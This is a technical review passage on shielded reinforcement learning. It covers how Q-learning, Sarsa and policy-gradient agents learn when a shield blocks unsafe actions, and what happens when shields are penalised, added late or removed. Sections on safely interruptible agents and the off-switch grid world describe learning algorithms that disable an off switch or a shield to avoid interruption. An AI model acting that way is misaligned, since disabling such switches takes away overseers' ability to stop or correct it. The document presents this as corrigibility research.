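| Objective | Algorithm | Choice at the fork | Proposal on the ledge | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Road | Either | 6 |
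| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Ledge | Cut | 4 |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Ledge | Cut | 4 |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Road | Cut | 6 |

Without a shield, all four objectives lead to the ledge, then cut, for a reward of 10. The proposed and executed actions are identical, so the two versions of Sarsa are the same. By the policy improvement theorem, a policy is optimal if it always picks the action with the highest value under its own value function. The equations therefore find the same policy in different ways. With the shield, they find different policies because each one uses the executed action in a different place.

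Leike and colleagues had earlier suggested that the result depends on whether the algorithm is off-policy or on-policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another, whereas on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn about the policy they follow. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but reaches the same result as Q-learning.

The empirical objective can also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt construct a case with three actions in which the environment interferes only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. If the policy picks action 3 with any lower probability, action 3 has the highest value, so a greedy policy should pick it with certainty. But the environment then substitutes a bad action at each return to that state, which lowers the value of action 3 to −0.8 and makes action 1, with a value of 2, the better choice,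 so no policy is greedy with respect to its own values. The case depends on the environment modifying actions based on the policy's probabilities, which a shield that checks only the state and the proposed action does not do.

### Actions the robot never executes

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the MDP without the shield, and that Empirical Sarsa converges if its objective has a solution. All three proofs keep the usual condition that the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. ε-greedy exploration normally meets this condition if the agent can keep returning to every state, but it isn't enough with a shield, because the agent can propose an action forever without executing it.

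The shield on the ledge always blocks cut, so the condition fails. If the algorithm updates only the entries for executed actions, the entry for cut keeps its initial value, as the entry for east does at the top of the stairs. The entry for careful becomes 4. Under Q-learning, the value of the ledge at the fork becomes the larger of 4 and the initial value of cut.

With an initial value of 0, the ledge is worth 4 and the robot takes the road. With an initial value of 20, the ledge appears to be worth 20, so a greedy robot takes it in every run, proposes cut and earns 4. Further training does not correct this mistake. The robot goes to the ledge if the initial value is above 6 and takes the road if it is below 6. Designers sometimes choose high initial values to encourage exploration, but this works only if the agent can find out that they are too high.

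A robot that started with zeros would take the road even if the reward for cutting the corner were 1,000, so it only seems to have learned about the shield. Neither initial value leads to the solution in the theorem, where the value of cut is exactly 10. In a large problem, a neural network replaces the table, and its estimate for a blocked action depends on what it has learned from other actions and states rather than on a single initial number.

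Now suppose the shield blocks cut only 90 percent of the time. The robot sometimes cuts the corner, so with enough exploration the entry for cut converges to 10. Q-learning then chooses the ledge regardless of the initial values, as the theorem predicts. The plan actually earns

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

on average, which is still less than the road. The ledge would be the better plan only if the shield blocked cut less than two thirds of the time. Empirical Sarsa estimates the ledge at 4.6 and takes the road.

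The theorem thus applies to the unreliable shield but not to the reliable one. Meeting its condition for a blocked action would require the agent to execute that dangerous action infinitely many times, which a shield with an absolute guarantee never allows.

### Learning despite interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the same difficulty with human supervisors. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it gets a reward of 0. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, working outside gives an average reward of only 0.5, and it learns to stay inside. Leaving the interrupted runs out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias.

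They describe an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

(1 − θI(s)) π(a | s) + θI(s) π_INT(a | s)

Here I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, π_INT is the policy the agent follows during an interruption (for example, stopping), and θ is an upper limit on how often the interruption takes effect. On the ledge, I would be 1 and π_INT would always choose the careful action.

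An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. More precisely, if interruptions stopped at some point in training, the learned policy might have a lower value from that point on than the best uninterrupted policy. This gap must shrink to zero as training continues, for any choice of I and π_INT and for some schedule in which θ rises to 1.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets this definition and that ordinary Sarsa does not. Their counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9, or move to the second state for a reward of 1. There it can get another 1 by returning, but an interruption forces it to take an action with a reward of 0. Staying in the first state is worth 1.8. Moving between the states is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions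 happen at least half the time. In that case, Sarsa learns to stay in the first state and so avoids being interrupted. "Safe Sarsa" fixes this by drawing the next action from the agent's own policy during an interruption, which is the same idea as Virtual Sarsa.

The limit θ is there because interrupting the agent every time can prevent it from learning the optimal policy, as the ledge shows. One of their schedules sets θ to 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. A robot that always proposed to cut the corner would then do so about 200 times in its first 10,000 visits to the ledge and about 2,000 times in its first million. The share of visits without an interruption falls toward zero, but the number of them grows without limit. That is acceptable when the interruption only keeps a robot out of the rain, but at the edge of a cliff the robot could fall each time it is not interrupted.

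The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building agents that do not resist correction. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a related goal called effective disbelief, in which an agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. This helps with a stop button, because an agent that acts as if nobody will press the button has no reason to stop anyone from pressing it. It is a drawback with a permanent shield, because the robot on the ledge loses 2 units of reward in every run by planning for an action it can't carry out.

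### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested this trade-off on two small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In the first, the agent must reach its goal through a cell where a supervisor permanently stops it in half of all attempts. It can prevent this by detouring to press a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky is on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment replaces 90 percent of the agent's actions with random ones, most of which lead away from the goal.

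| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The desired behaviour is to leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky, and no algorithm did both. Algorithms that account for modified actions avoid the whisky but disable the switch, while those that don't leave the switch alone but also fail to anticipate how the whisky will affect them.

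Each algorithm reached the same final policy in all its runs (at least ten per algorithm), although individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies during training. The off-switch grid is not a strict test of the convergence theorem, because the environment overrides all the agent's actions after the supervisor stops it. The agent therefore never executes the alternative actions in that position.

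Langlois and Everitt explain the pattern with two incentives. With an adversarial state incentive, the algorithm favours policies that steer the agent toward states where modifications restrict it less, for example by hiding from a supervisor. With an adversarial policy incentive, it favours policies that reduce the effect of a modification at the current step, for example by choosing an action that doesn't trigger it. Reward maximisation can create both incentives, the empirical objective can create only the state incentive, and the other two objectives create neither.

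The state incentive is harmless at the fork, where it sends the robot down the road. But suppose the fork also has a switch that turns off the shield and reduces the reward by 1. Turning off the shield, taking the ledge and cutting the corner earns 9. Both an evolution strategy and Empirical Sarsa would learn to disable the shield, since 9 is more than 6. Q-learning wouldn't, provided its entry for cut had converged to 10, because it would assign a higher value to going straight to the ledge.

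With a shield that always blocks, this protection depends on the initial values. If the state records whether the shield is on, the Q-value for cutting the corner with the shield on stays at its initial 0. Q-learning then compares 4 for the ledge, 6 for the road and 9 for the switch, and learns to turn the shield off. Engineers who rely on Q-learning not to turn off a shield need to check what values it assigns to the actions that the shield never lets through. It is safer to make the switch unreachable for the agent.

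### Treating the shield as part of the environment

Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if it recorded the action the agent chose instead of the random one that replaced it. The drunken stumbling would then count as a property of the environment. The same change works for the shield. If φ(s, a) is the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes a, the new environment has

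transition probabilities P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and rewards R(s, φ(s, a))

On the ledge, proposing cut and proposing careful now both yield 4. At the fork, the ledge is worth 4 and the road is worth 6, so the Q-learning agent takes the road. The initial value of cut no longer matters in the long run, because the agent only has to propose cut for the algorithm to update the entry for cut, and ε-greedy exploration ensures that the agent proposes it.

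*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction to answer the common objection that safety filters, the control engineer's counterpart of shields, limit what an agent can achieve. It calls the new environment a filtered MDP and adds to the earlier convergence result a proof that the best policy in the filtered MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original MDP.

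With a perfect filter, choosing the best proposal gives the same value as choosing the best safe action. The filter always executes a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe, so the agent can take any safe action but no unsafe one. The result also holds approximately. For example, if training comes within 0.5 of the best value in the filtered MDP, the executed policy's value is within 0.5 of the best safe policy's.

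This is consistent with the result that Q-learning can end up on the ledge, because the theorems concern algorithms that record the same events differently. When the robot proposes cut, Langlois and Everitt's algorithm records "careful, reward 4", while an algorithm in the filtered MDP records "cut, reward 4". Both use the same equation and reward function.

Oh and colleagues compare the shielded agent with the best safe policy, which earns 6 in the example, rather than with an unshielded agent, which could earn 10. If a stricter shield blocked the road as well, the best remaining plan would earn 4. The theorem applies only to the policy and the filter together, because the tie on the ledge gives the policy no reason to stop proposing "cut".

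*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield executed, so that each action's estimate reflects what that action does. In the ledge example, this alone leaves the entry for cut at its initial value. The algorithm can avoid the problem by also assigning the reward to the proposed action, or by taking the maximum in its update only over actions that the shield allows. The second option is natural with a pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues treat as a new MDP without the unsafe actions.

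A modification can become part of an ordinary MDP only if its effect in a state depends only on the policy's choice in that state, which rules out a supervisor who inspects the rest of the policy. If the shield has a memory, the agent must also see the memory's contents, as the water tank showed. The risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues meets this requirement because it is part of the state. Alshiekh and colleagues note an exception for simple rules such as "never enter this area", where the current state already determines what the shield will do.

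For continuous actions, Markgraf and colleagues compared putting the safeguard in the environment with putting it in the policy. Here too, the choice determines which action the algorithm treats as the agent's own.

### Policy gradient methods

These theorems about tables don't establish what policy gradient methods do. At the fork, these methods compare the returns of whole runs, which are 6 by the road and 4 by the ledge, so they should come to favour the road. But Langlois and Everitt found that REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, doesn't in general match any of their four objectives.

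Langlois and Everitt used a task with one state and three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The environment inverts the policy's preferences, so the actions the policy makes least probable are the most likely to be executed. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the first action and received −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put 65 percent on the worst action and received 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost equally between the first two actions and received the lowest reward, −0.54. No shield would invert preferences like this, but the result shows that updating a policy with rewards doesn't guarantee that it will maximise them. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of REINFORCE to later work, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy search methods can be made safely interruptible.

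*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses a simpler case, in which an outside controller takes over completely in certain states. The gradient is zero in those states, as it is for a masked action, so only the other steps train the policy. If a controller always took over on the ledge, training could still teach the robot to take the road, but not what to do on the ledge. According to the paper, a policy can remain unreliable in the states that most often trigger interventions.

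### A shield that changes during training

The convergence argument for a shield inside the environment requires the shield's corrections to stay fixed. If they change, the same proposed action in the same state has different consequences at different times, and the table has no single set of values to converge to.

Suppose the robot has proposed cut 1,000 times, always earning 4. New data then show that the corner is safe, and the shield stops blocking it. The best plan is now the ledge, which earns 10. But with a step size of 1/n, which standard convergence proofs allow, the entry for cut is the average of all past rewards. More than 500 further attempts are needed to raise that average above 6, and a greedy robot on the road makes such attempts only when it explores. With a constant step size of 0.1, four attempts are enough, but the estimates keep fluctuating if rewards vary from run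 to run.

A change in the other direction causes a sudden loss of reward. If the shield starts to block the action "cut" after the robot has learned to rely on it, the robot keeps taking the ledge and earns 4 until its estimates adjust.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that reward dropped when the shield was first updated, and that updates temporarily reduced performance in three of the five test environments. The agents had adapted to one set of restrictions and then had to learn under another.

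Learning can still converge under a changing shield if the shield's classifications eventually stop changing. Everything the agent learned earlier then acts as an initial setting, and the usual proof applies from that point on. The classifications can stop changing once the risk estimates are precise enough to place every action clearly above or below the threshold. Langlois and Everitt's general theorem is slightly more permissive for algorithms like Sarsa, since the rule that selects the next action may keep changing throughout training as long as it approaches a limit.

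The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem because the shield is complete before the agent starts to learn, so the agent's objective stays fixed during training.

### What a penalty changes

A penalty of c for each intervention changes the training objective to

expected return − c × (expected number of interventions)

if both terms use the same discounting. On the ledge, with the reward credited to the proposed action, cut is now worth 4 − c and careful is still worth 4. Even a small penalty breaks the tie, and the policy learns to propose careful.

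In theory, penalising interventions doesn't change the best executed behaviour. The robot could have proposed any action that a fixed shield makes it take, and it would have earned the same reward without the penalty. The best policies under the new objective are therefore the ones, among the best shielded policies, that never trigger an intervention. This argument assumes that the shield leaves safe proposals alone and that the agent can observe everything that affects the shield's decisions.

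The agent's exploration can change this result. Suppose the reward for careful were 7 instead of 4, which would make the ledge the best shielded plan. A robot that picks at random on 20 percent of its steps proposes cut on 10 percent of its visits to the ledge. With a penalty of 20 for each of these proposals, the average penalty is 2 per visit. If Sarsa records the proposed actions, it includes this penalty and values the ledge at 5, so the robot takes the road and receives 6 instead of 7. Without the penalty, it would have taken the ledge. Q-learning isn't affected, because it uses the value of the best action, which is careful, even if the robot sometimes proposes cut. Sarsa also returns to the ledge if exploration gradually stops.

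A penalty can help when the algorithm otherwise credits only executed actions. If the robot receives only a penalty of −1 when the shield blocks cut, its estimated value for cut falls from an initial 20 toward −1 as it repeats the proposal. The ledge is then worth 4 at the fork, and the robot takes the road. The penalty replaces the data that the shield had removed, but the value the robot learns for cut differs from both the 10 in the designers' reward function and the 4 that the robot receives when it proposes the action.

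## Safety and performance while the shield is active

A shield with an absolute guarantee prevents every violation that its model covers, whatever algorithm trains the agent. Experiments with an active shield therefore mostly measure how many steps the agent needs to learn and how much reward it earns in the end. In most of these experiments, shielded agents learn faster than unshielded agents and earn at least as much reward. The exceptions mainly involve shields that block too much and shields that engineers add only after training.

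### Two drone deliveries

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates absolute and probabilistic shields on a simulated drone that delivers a package across a grid. The shields were pre-shields, and the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Every agent, shielded or not, received a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for a collision.

In one demonstration, a second drone shares the airspace, and in the shield's model this drone tries to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid the other drone and earned about the same reward, but it had collisions while learning.

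In the other demonstration, a drone must avoid buildings while flying in wind, which has a 5 percent chance of pushing it downwind at each step. The shield looks 20 steps ahead, with a risk threshold of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where a collision was fairly likely. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from the walls. With a threshold of 0, it flew all the way around. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations, but the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 earned the highest rewards and learned fastest.

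A rough calculation shows why a small tolerance matters so much. If the wind is blowing toward a building in the next cell, one step carries a collision risk of about 5 percent, which is above the lower threshold and right at the higher one. One cell farther out, a collision takes two gusts in a row, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25 percent. Both tolerant shields allow that risk. A shield with a threshold of 0 blocks the gap wherever a series of gusts could push the drone into a wall whatever it does.

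### Slippery tiles and a patrolling opponent

Pranger and Könighofer also compared PPO with and without a pre-shield in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds that they released with their software library in June 2026. They averaged the results over five runs.

In the first grid, the agent has to pass lava on slippery tiles, where it slips sideways with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. The shields blocked actions whose risk of ever leading to a fall was above a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times. Some falls are expected because the thresholds are above zero and the shield allows the least risky action when none meets the threshold.

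The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Average reward can hide such failures, since an agent that reaches the goal in 95 percent of runs and falls in the other 5 percent still averages 0.90.

In the second grid, the agent must reach its goal without being caught by an opponent on patrol. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent soon learned to do so. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low. In the drone demonstration, however, an unshielded agent learned to avoid its opponent, so the advantage of a shield depends on how hard it is to learn about the danger by trial and error.

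### Which results the design guarantees

A shield with an absolute guarantee prevents all violations by design when the conditions of its proof hold, so a violation in an experiment under those conditions would reveal a programming error. The fall in violations at lower positive thresholds is partly an empirical result, because the limit applies to single actions and not to whole runs.

A shield only removes options, so if the agents have the same information and reward function, the best shielded policy can't earn more reward than the best unshielded one. For the same reason, a lower threshold can't raise the best achievable reward. When a shielded agent does earn more, the unshielded agent has failed to find a better policy that was available to it. For example, the unshielded drone could have flown the safer route between the buildings and earned as much as the shielded drones.

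The theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't predict how long training takes to reach the reward of the best safe policy. Differences in learning speed, and in reward after limited training, have to be measured in experiments.

### Why blocking can speed up learning

A shield can prevent runs from ending early. Suppose a robot exploring at random has to cross ten cells to reach a reward, with a 10 percent chance of a fatal mistake in each cell. It survives the crossing in about 35 percent of runs (0.9¹⁰). A shield that blocks these mistakes lets the robot reach the reward almost three times as often, which matters most when there is no other reward along the way.

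The shield also reduces the number of action sequences the agent has to search. With four actions in each of ten cells, there are about a million possible sequences. If the shield blocks one action in each cell, about 59,000 remain.

Oh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs for each method. In the "Circle" task, the car gets more reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. In the "Goal" task, it drives to a fixed target among four pillars. One shield simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a safe state. It had no violations in either task. A second shield, which needed less computation, used a neural network's estimate of safety. It had some violations, but fewer than two unshielded methods: soft actor-critic, with each run ending at the first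 violation, and a constrained optimisation method. Soft actor-critic was also used to train the shielded agents.

The simulating shield led to much faster learning and a higher return in Circle, but made little difference to either in Goal. Oh and colleagues suggest that in Circle, driving faster brings the car closer to hitting the wall, so the shield prevents many failures. In Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway.

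Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record of earlier runs, separates the two effects. A shield can't prevent failures in data that already exist, so any benefit must come from ruling out actions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shielded methods did better than unshielded ones when data were scarce, but both usually performed similarly with enough data. With little data, an algorithm can badly overestimate the value of a dangerous action, and the shield keeps it from acting on that error.

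### Why blocking can slow learning or lower reward

A shield also prevents the agent from learning about the actions it blocks. If an action is truly unsafe, the reward that follows it is of no use while the shield is active. But a shield may also block safe actions, and the agent then never learns their value. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise, so a restrictive shield may slow learning even if it blocks only unsafe actions.

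*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) shows how much a shield's precision can affect reward. Its shields divide a continuous state space into cells and treat a cell as safe only if the agent can stay safe from every point in it. They therefore treat cells that straddle the edge of the safe region as unsafe. Changing the coordinates can make the cells fit that edge better. In a satellite task, an agent earned a reward of 1.123 without a shield, 0.786 with a shield in the original coordinates, and 1.499 with one in the new coordinates. The shield in the new coordinates also gave the best results in the other two tasks, although the theory behind the method does not predict reward.

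A shield can thus be too restrictive because its model is coarse as well as because its threshold is low. In the gravity-well task described earlier, better risk estimates could have recovered about half of the reward lost to the shield. The rest of the loss was due to the safety limit itself.

### Training under a shield or adding one later

Engineers sometimes add a shield only after training. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a finished policy may need one because training had no hard safety limits or because the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one.

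*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of agent: those trained under a shield, those given a shield only after training, and those that relied on penalties alone. The last two kinds trained with a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for a violation. The five tasks included keeping a ball bouncing, following another car closely, and running an oil pump. The experimenters ran each training ten times with Uppaal Stratego's learning algorithm and tested each result on 1,000 runs.

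With small penalties for breaking the safety rules, the unshielded agents had the lowest costs but still broke the rules. Larger penalties reduced the violations but didn't guarantee safety. Agents trained under a shield did better overall than those that received one later. In the car-following task, agents that received the shield later had an average cost of 11,371, and the shield intervened 13.5 times on average. Agents trained under the shield had an average cost of 6,912.

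Part of the loss might have come from poor substitute actions, since the late shield chose at random among the safe ones, so Brorholt and colleagues tried three other rules for choosing them. Minimising cost reduced it only to 10,768 and raised interventions to 17.4. Minimising interventions slightly increased the cost, as did following the agent's own preferences. Most of the loss therefore came from the policy itself.

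The shields in this study have not been formally proven safe, because the experimenters estimated the possible transitions from simulations. For the bouncing ball, they tested the shield with an agent that chose actions at random and found no safety violations in a million runs, which is strong statistical evidence that the shield is safe.

### Why a late shield disrupts a policy

In the example of the road and the ledge, a robot trained without a shield takes the ledge to cut the corner for a reward of 10. If engineers add the shield after training, it corrects the dangerous action of cutting the corner, and the robot receives only 4, less than the 6 it would have received on the road. The shield does not correct the robot's earlier mistake of choosing the ledge, because that choice is safe.

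Penalties can reduce this problem. A penalty of 5 for cutting the corner lowers the value of that plan to 5, so even an unshielded robot takes the road, and a shield added later has nothing to correct.

A late shield can also lead a policy into unfamiliar situations. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) points out that a correction puts the system on a new trajectory, which may lead to violations that would not have occurred without the shield. Counting an unshielded policy's violations therefore doesn't show how often a shield will have to intervene.

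In simulated diabetes care, a shield's corrections sometimes made blood sugar swing between high and low. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added shields to trained policies that manage blood sugar. A shield with fixed rules responded to high blood sugar with a large dose of insulin. The dose could push blood sugar too low, which triggered a recommendation to eat, and blood sugar rose again. Results with this shield were often worse than with no shield. A shield that predicted the effects of each action usually improved results, although the fixed-rule shield could do better when the original policy was poor.

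### Newer comparisons

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, repeated the comparison with a drone trained to follow a figure-eight path. The path extends slightly beyond the permitted area, so a safe drone can't follow it exactly. They trained each version five times with PPO and tested it from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250.

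All the agents in the table had the shield on during testing, and none broke a safety limit. The fourth column measures how abruptly the control signal changed.

| Shield in training | Penalty weight | Return in testing | Signal change | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 200.2 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No | 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No | 1 per violation | 199.1 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
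| Yes | 1 × squared correction | 214.1 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Yes | 100 × squared correction | 202.4 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The agent trained with neither a shield nor a penalty had a return of 222.1, which fell by about 10 percent when the shield was added after training. It also showed chattering, a jerky motion that occurs when a policy repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit and the shield repeatedly corrects them. A well-chosen penalty recovered nearly half of the lost return. The best agent trained under the shield had a return only 2 percent higher than the best penalised one, a small difference given standard deviations of about 14. The difference in safety during training was far larger. The remaining 0.22 percent of violations occurred because the experimenters had softened the shield's limits so that it could always find a solution.

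Shielded training also needed less data, passing a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training. However, each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return took roughly twice the computing time. Needing fewer steps matters more on a real robot, where each step is slow or expensive. The shielded agents also started every training run from a state where the shield could keep them safe, and this change alone sped up learning considerably.

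Each version of the agent flew a real drone five times. The agent trained with neither a shield nor a penalty scored 263.5 out of a maximum return of 375. The best agent trained under a shield scored 316.1, and one trained with a penalty alone scored 311.7.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty was less effective than a shield in a navigation task. They trained agents with PPO to reach a goal among obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. With a shield in both training and testing, the agent succeeded in 98.8 percent of layouts. An agent trained only with a penalty for unsafe proposals succeeded in 91.9 percent, and one with neither succeeded in 51.4 percent. The agent with neither lost 1 point for a collision but could earn up to 20 points per step for approaching the goal.

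A policy trained under a shield can adapt to the shield's corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes this in a simulated drifting car. Early in training, the shield changed the planned path heavily, and runs still ended early because the car strayed too far from its course. Later, the agent proposed smoother paths that needed fewer corrections. It also learned faster and earned more reward than an agent trained without the shield.

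Opponents make the comparison harder because they can seek out a policy's weaknesses. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a shield against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then kept that shield on while the robot learned and played the game.

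In simulation, with 3,900 matches per pairing, these robots won more often than robots trained with eight other safe learning methods. They also lost least to the strongest opponent they faced. A penalty or cost limit may be enough against the opponents a robot meets in training but fail against a new one. Wu and colleagues prove that with perfect shields, a player at equilibrium can't gain by switching to another safe strategy. Their own shields are neural networks, which may not be perfect, so the robots' success in play is an empirical result that the proof doesn't guarantee.

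### A case where a late shield worked well

In *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, Kim, Kothari and colleagues (2023) found a large benefit from adding a shield only at test time. Their robot leads a person through a building and follows commands such as "go straight" or "turn left". The shield uses laser distance measurements to predict where the robot and the person will be after the next step, and blocks actions that could make either hit something.

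A distributed version of PPO trained the policies in simulation, typically for 10 million steps. During training, the shield could block unsafe actions completely or only reduce their probability. During testing, it blocked them completely in every row except the first.

| Shield in training | Collision-free runs, ideal sensors | Collisions per run, ideal sensors | Collision-free runs, noisy sensors | Collisions per run, noisy sensors |
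|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and none in testing | 32% | 8.20 | 52% | 3.96 |
| None | 92% | 1.40 | 72% | 3.16 |
| Mild (factor 0.9) | 88% | 1.80 | 64% | 2.52 |
| Medium (factor 0.5) | 84% | 1.46 | 84% | 1.48 |
| Strong (factor 0.1) | 96% | 0.04 | 68% | 4.12 |
| Complete blocking | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |

With ideal sensors, the late shield raised the share of collision-free runs from 32 to 92 percent, close to the best result of any agent. With noisy sensors, training with medium suppression worked better than the late shield, with 84 percent of runs collision-free compared with 72 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that this training helped the policy adapt to the shield. But the results don't change steadily with the strength of suppression, and the table includes no measure of variation between training runs, so small differences mean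 little.

Kim and colleagues report that complete blocking made training fail with both kinds of sensor, probably because the agent explored too little. Masks don't always cause this failure, since the drone and MiniGridSafe agents learned well under complete blocking. Their shields used an exact model of a small grid, whereas Kim and colleagues' shield relied on laser measurements with blind spots.

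A late shield may also have suited the guide robot because a blocked step delays it little. It can step sideways around an obstacle and carry on down the corridor, while the robot on the ledge has already lost its chance to take the road. The two studies also measured different things. Brorholt and colleagues found that a late shield worsened performance on the task, while the guide-robot comparison counted only collisions. A shield that greatly reduces collisions can still make the robot slower or its route less direct, which collision counts would not show.

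## What the policy does once the shield is removed

Engineers may want to switch off a shield after training. It takes computing time at every step, it may block too much, and on a real robot it may need cleaner measurements than the sensors provide. Scarbro and colleagues describe keeping the shield on as a monitor after training, or discarding it once the agent has learned an optimal policy. Discarding it is safe only if the policy makes the safe choices itself, and even an optimal policy may not. For the robot on the ledge, proposing "cut" and proposing "careful" earn the same reward while the shield is on, so training doesn't favour the careful proposal.

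Experimenters can check whether a trained policy depends on its shield by running it with and without the shield. A policy that does much worse without the shield depends on it.

### Two-player Snake

Könighofer and colleagues ran this test on their version of Snake. A player wins by eating all the apples of its colour before the opponent finishes its own, or by cutting the opponent off so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The shield looks 15 steps ahead and blocks directions that risk a collision.

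The first experiment used a simple Q-learning agent whose only input was the distance to the next apple. It received a reward of 10 for an apple, 50 for a win and −100 for a loss. In 100 games after training, the shielded agent won 96 with its shield still on, and the unshielded agent won 54. An agent with that input can't learn where the other snake is, so the shielded agent's safety had to come from the shield.

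The next two agents used neural networks that took as input the map and the positions of both snakes and all the apples. The cautious agent's reward was 30 for each apple, 100 for winning by eating apples, −100 for a loss or a tie, and nothing for cutting off its opponent. The risk-seeking agent's reward was only 10 for each apple but 100 for any win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. This scheme rewarded it for getting close to the other snake.

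Agents trained for 270,000 steps in each of four conditions. One condition had no shield, and one had an ordinary shield that blocked any direction with a collision risk above 1 percent. The other two had what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield, which also gives the agent a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocks, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. The strict informed shield used the same 1 percent threshold, and the loose one blocked only directions with a risk above 50 percent.

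Each trained version of the risk-seeking agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1 percent shield:

| Shield in training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield | Wins the shield added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Ordinary | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed, strict | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed, loose | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on during the test, no snake lost through a collision, and the four versions did about equally well. With the shield off, the version that had trained without one was clearly the best. During training, though, all three shielded versions had earned more reward than the unshielded one.

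Könighofer and colleagues also paused the cautious agent's training every 10,000 steps to have it play 1,000 games without a shield. The version trained without a shield again had fewer collisions and earned more reward than the versions trained with one. With this agent, however, training with the strict informed shield led to clearly fewer collisions than training with either of the other two shields.

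### Why the penalty taught so little

Könighofer and colleagues attribute the ordinary shield's result to the agent never experiencing the bad outcomes of blocked actions. Since a blocked action never leads to a crash, the agent has no experience that would lower the action's value, and the action can look like a good alternative once the shield is off.

An unshielded snake loses 100 when it crashes, whereas an informed shield subtracts 100 at a junction several steps earlier, when the corridor ahead may still be empty and a collision is only possible. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this gap between the penalty and the harm makes the danger harder to learn.

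Distance can't be the whole explanation. The strict shield penalises more remote risks than the loose one, so the agent should have learned less from it, but seems to have learned more. The strict shield also penalises many more actions, which may have mattered more than distance. Training under a shield also led the risk-seeking agents to concentrate on cutting off the other snake instead of avoiding it and eating apples. This strategy works well while the shield prevents crashes, but poorly without it.

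Testing a policy on a thousand games gives its win rate to within about three percentage points, so luck in the test games could explain the gap between the two informed shields, but not the gap between 870 and 698 wins. But the table has only one result for each condition and doesn't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. The study shows that shielded training doesn't always produce a safe policy. It doesn't establish how often such training fails, or whether the same would happen in a task where crashes are rare or the danger is easier to recognise.

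### Dependence in other tasks

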